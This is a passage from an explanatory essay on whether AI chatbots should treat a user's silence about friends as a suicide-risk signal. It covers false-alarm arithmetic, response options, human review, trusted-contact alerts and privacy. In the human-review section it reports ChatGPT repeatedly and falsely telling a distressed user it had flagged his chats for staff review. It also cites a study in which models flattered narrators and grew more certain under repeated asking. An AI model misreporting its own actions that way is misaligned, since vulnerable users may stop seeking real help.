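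Reiley believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress. That is possible, but one case can't establish it. Reiley also says her daughter was deeply ashamed of struggling, so without the chatbot she might have told nobody.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a company monitors one million users, of whom 0.2% are at risk. Its detector flags 70% of the people at risk (its sensitivity, or recall) and does not flag 95% of everyone else (its specificity).

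| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 49,900 | 51,300 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 948,100 | 948,700 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is:

share right = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Here p is the share of users at risk. The result is 1,400 ÷ 51,300, or 2.7%, so about 36 of every 37 flags are false alarms. The detector still has some use, because a flagged person is over 40 times as likely to be at risk as an unflagged one.

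Catching more of the people at risk would hardly raise the share of flags that are right. Even with perfect sensitivity, only 3.9% would be right. Specificity matters far more. If sensitivity stayed at 70%, a specificity of 99% would make 12% of flags right, and 99.9% would make 58% right. But a stricter threshold would probably also miss more of the people at risk.

The 0.2% is close to a published figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this would be 1.35 million people a week out of 900 million users. These figures include only people who said something, and nobody knows how many others are in danger and silent. The 70% and 95% are also assumptions, probably generous ones for a signal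 as weak as absence.

OpenAI acknowledges the same problem even when detecting risk from what people write. It accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations and compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### What a mistake costs

Whether 2.7% is good enough depends on what happens after the flag. If a response brings each flagged person at risk an average benefit B and does each flagged person who is fine an average harm H, it does more good than harm overall when:

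1,400 × B > 49,900 × H, or B > about 36 × H

A question such as "How are things apart from the sleep?" might pass, because most people who are fine would lose only a few seconds, and some would be glad to be asked. A message telling Nora's sister that Nora may be in danger would probably fail. Messages like it would reach 36 wrong families for each right one, and each mistake could frighten a relative, embarrass the user and damage their trust in each other.

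A question can also bring new information. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of the 1,400 people at risk answer that things are bad, and that 1% of the 49,900 others say something equally worrying. Then 700 worrying answers come from people at risk and 499 from the others, so 58% come from people at risk. The company would then be responding to something the person had said, which existing safety systems handle better than silence.

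The other 700 people at risk would say they were fine, or ignore the question. Many patients deny suicidal thoughts, so a reassuring answer doesn't rule out risk. With these numbers, the chance that a flagged person is at risk would fall from 2.7% to 1.4% after such an answer, still seven times the rate among all users.

### Reading too much into little evidence

A language model that correctly detects a silence may still explain it wrongly. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to explain another person's ambiguous behaviour in 604 short accounts of social events. In one, a friend offers the narrator a concert ticket, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. Each account came in three versions: on its own, after the narrator mentioned symptoms of depression, and after the narrator mentioned symptoms of social anxiety.

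Without a disclosure, 30% of the models' first explanations were negative, involving things like distress, hostility or bad circumstances. For the same event, the share was 39% when the narrator had mentioned symptoms of depression and 34% when they had mentioned social anxiety. After a disclosure, the explanations also gave a slightly kinder account of how the other person saw the narrator. Fong and colleagues suggest the models were protecting the narrator's self-image.

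The narrator then asked three more times but added no new facts. They said that they kept replaying the event and, finally, that they needed a clear answer.

| Wording of the explanations | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Merely possible | 94–96% | 61–66% |
| Likely or preferred | 1–2% | 29–34% |
| Highly certain | 3–5% | About 5% |

The ranges cover the three versions. Much of the shift may come from differences in the questions, because the first asked for as many explanations as possible and the later ones asked for a few sentences. In a fairer test, the models answered the final question with and without the earlier conversation. They were more certain after the conversation, so repeated asking had some effect.

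The models rarely expressed strong certainty, and most of the cases came from DeepSeek-V3.1. After a disclosure of depression, its final answers gave highly certain explanations 25% of the time, while six of the eight models stayed below 2%.

The study covers other people's behaviour, not the narrator's own state or silences, and it didn't include the leading commercial models. It still suggests two precautions. If the history shows that Nora sleeps badly, a model may favour a sad explanation for Ines's absence, so reviewers should see the counts separately from the interpretation. And a system that checks the same silence every week should do so without its earlier answers, which may otherwise strengthen the suspicion when nothing new has happened.

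### From doing nothing to alerting someone

Specialists don't agree on what a chatbot should do even when a user openly describes a crisis. In October 2026, Giacomazzo reported in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company relies on experts who are unsure how best to handle such cases. Reiley rejected that answer. A suspicion that rests only on silence has less evidence behind it, so the mildest responses deserve the most attention.

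| Response | What it might look like for Nora | Who learns of the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | An answer about earplugs | Nobody |
| An open question | The same answer, then "How are things otherwise?" | Perhaps Nora |
| Naming the change | "You used to mention Ines a lot. How is she?" | Nora |
| Suggesting contact | Advice to ring a friend or see a doctor | Nora |
| Human review | Nothing she can see, unless the company tells her | Company staff |
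| Alerting someone | A message to her sister | Someone in her life |

Doing nothing is correct for about 36 flags in 37, and it keeps the chatbot from fussing over users. But it leaves the 1,400 people who are at risk without help. A system could also say nothing at first and still use the suspicion later. If Nora asked how many sleeping pills are safe, her silence about her friends would be a reason to answer more carefully, much as an earlier statement carried forward in a safety summary would be.

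An open question lets Nora supply the explanation herself. It doesn't reveal that anyone has been counting, and it doesn't require the chatbot to assume anything about her life. Its one serious drawback is that a personal question also keeps people talking to the chatbot. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model of general chatbots is to keep people engaged for as long as possible. If Nora has lost touch with her friends, a chatbot that asks about her feelings every night could replace them. It would be safer to ask once and drop the subject if she doesn't take it up.

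Naming the change is more honest, because Nora can see why the chatbot is asking and can correct it. Li, Jiang and Liu similarly recommend that when a system keeps relying on a mistaken assumption, it should ask the user to confirm or correct it. But the remark could hurt Nora if Ines has died or the two have quarrelled, and it would unsettle anyone who didn't know the system kept track. The chatbot should mention only the change in the conversations, without suggesting that Nora has stopped seeing Ines.

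Companies already train chatbots to suggest contact with other people. OpenAI reports that after an update in October 2025, unsatisfactory replies to users who seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT fell by about 80%. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, experts found 42% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from an older one, GPT-4o. Both figures measure the chatbot's replies, not whether users went on to contact a friend.

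Rottenberg's case is a reason for doubt. ChatGPT advised her to talk to a therapist when she already had one, and to contact trusted people when she was living with her parents. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because it came as a long list of bullet points. Whiteside would have explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist, and would have told her that many people have survived the same situation after finding someone to trust. That approach makes sense for someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts, but Nora may have had dinner with Ines last night, and advice to reach out to a friend would irritate her.

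#### Human review

A trained person can recognise when a program has misread a joke, a novel in progress or a pasted cover letter, but reviewers are scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Checking silences would add a great deal of work. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each of the 51,300 flags, one round of checks would take 8,550 hours, or a 40-hour week for about 214 people. For 900 million users, a weekly round would need more than 190,000 reviewers. Ten minutes is optimistic, because the reviewer would have to compare weeks of sessions rather than read one alarming message.

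A reviewer might not know the answer either, because they would see only the same sessions as the program. The clinicians who advised OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time even on what a good reply looks like, before any correction for chance.

A chatbot should also not promise a review that isn't happening, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Fortune (2025) describes a user named Brooks, who spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while talking to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the complete chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for people at OpenAI to review.

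#### Alerts

The case for alerting a friend or relative is that they can do things a program can't, such as knock on the door. Rottenberg's parents lived in the same house and were already looking for doctors for her. If they had known what she was typing, they could at least have asked her about it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's version for adults, which works in stages:

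1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
3. Trained reviewers read the case, aiming to finish in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes no transcript.

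This design limits several harms. The user chose the contact, hears about the possible alert first and can remove the contact at any time. But the process starts only when the user writes about self-harm, so Nora's silence would never trigger it. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers, and the announcement contains no data on whether alerts help.

Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction. She told NPR that users can switch to another account, and that a contact who declines the invitation could add to a person's distress. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) also reports that someone in crisis may find the feature difficult to set up. Users whose friends have really disappeared may have nobody to nominate. Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation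 and ask what is going on. That would keep the matter between the user and a professional, but it would need even more staff than review does.

Alerts also miss cases, as they did in Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, though OpenAI disputed the findings (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

The strongest argument against alerts is that people may stop talking. In an essay quoted in Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death*, Reiley wondered whether her daughter had hidden her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared inpatient treatment or involuntary commitment. Talking to a chatbot, Reiley wrote, "had fewer consequences". If talking to chatbots starts to have the same consequences, some users will stop talking there too. An alert could also reach the wrong person, such as a controlling partner who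 is the reason the user's friends have disappeared.

The police are a more drastic recipient. In 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might refer imminent threats of serious harm to others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. If a company doesn't contact the police when a user describes suicidal thoughts, it would be hard to justify alerting anyone, let alone the police, when a user stops mentioning a friend.

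### The privacy objection

A filter for explicit cues can score each message and then discard it, but a detector of absence has to keep records, because nobody knows in advance which friend or hobby will disappear. Those records cover the people, activities and moods in every user's life, including the 998,000 users in the example who are not at risk. They also cover Ines, who may never have used the product or agreed to be recorded.

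The resulting profile could show that Nora is becoming lonely, which could help an advertiser or a fraudster as easily as a counsellor. A thief, a court order or a change of company policy could release the profile. Every flag would also be a guess about someone's mental health, and most of those guesses would be wrong.

The objection applies even if nothing leaks. People ordinarily protect their privacy by keeping quiet, and they lose that protection if a system treats quiet as a symptom, because leaving something out becomes another way of disclosing it. Nora would have to keep reporting on her friends to avoid suspicion.

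Recent reporting makes it harder to answer these worries by asking users to trust the company. After Cox's story, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reported that opting out does not remove earlier eligible chats from review, and that memory summaries can give reviewers extra context about a person even without a username. A detector of absence would need to keep something close to such a summary. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. A company that profiled silences without telling users would have trouble meeting that duty.

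Li, Jiang and Liu favour tracking patterns over time but accept much of this objection. They write that such work "must not become a justification for unlimited surveillance", and that a safety measure that expands unrelated data collection can create a new risk. Their remedies include collecting less data, keeping it for a limited time, asking for consent and giving users visible controls.

Deleting conversations early conflicts with the need for a baseline. At the pace of the volunteers in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Nora's 55 sessions span about 85 days. If the company deleted everything after 30 days, only four or five of her early sessions would remain by the end of her later period, too few to show that she used to write about her friends. A 90-day limit would be enough for her, but not for someone who uses the system less often.

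Storing less detail works better than storing full detail for a short time. After each session, a program could record only whether the user had mentioned a friend, a relative or a leisure activity, and then discard the text it had analysed. Nora's baseline would be 40 rows of ticks, with no names, quotations or moods. It would show if she stopped mentioning friends altogether, but not if she stopped mentioning Ines while still mentioning others. Nobody could check the original text to correct a mistake either, which is a real loss because models often misread.

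User-visible controls would let Nora see those rows, fix errors, pause the count or delete it. They could also spare the system from having to form a suspicion. If she had asked for a monthly chart of what she writes about, she could notice the empty column herself, and only she knows what it means. A chart might distress some people, and someone in a crisis may never open it, but it gives the information first to the person with the best claim to it.

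Consent answers most of the objection for people who give it, provided that permission to look for silences doesn't also cover training models or selling advertisements. It doesn't answer the objection for Ines, although a record without names nearly does. Requiring consent also reduces coverage. If 5% of the million users opted in, and people at risk did so at the same rate, the detector would cover 100 of the 2,000 people at risk and flag 70 of those 100. People who are already withdrawing may be less likely to opt in.

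Nora could instead choose a response in advance, during a good month. She might allow the chatbot to ask her one question if she stops mentioning her friends, and forbid it to contact her family. She would have to be free to change her mind, so she could also switch off the arrangement in the week when it might have helped.
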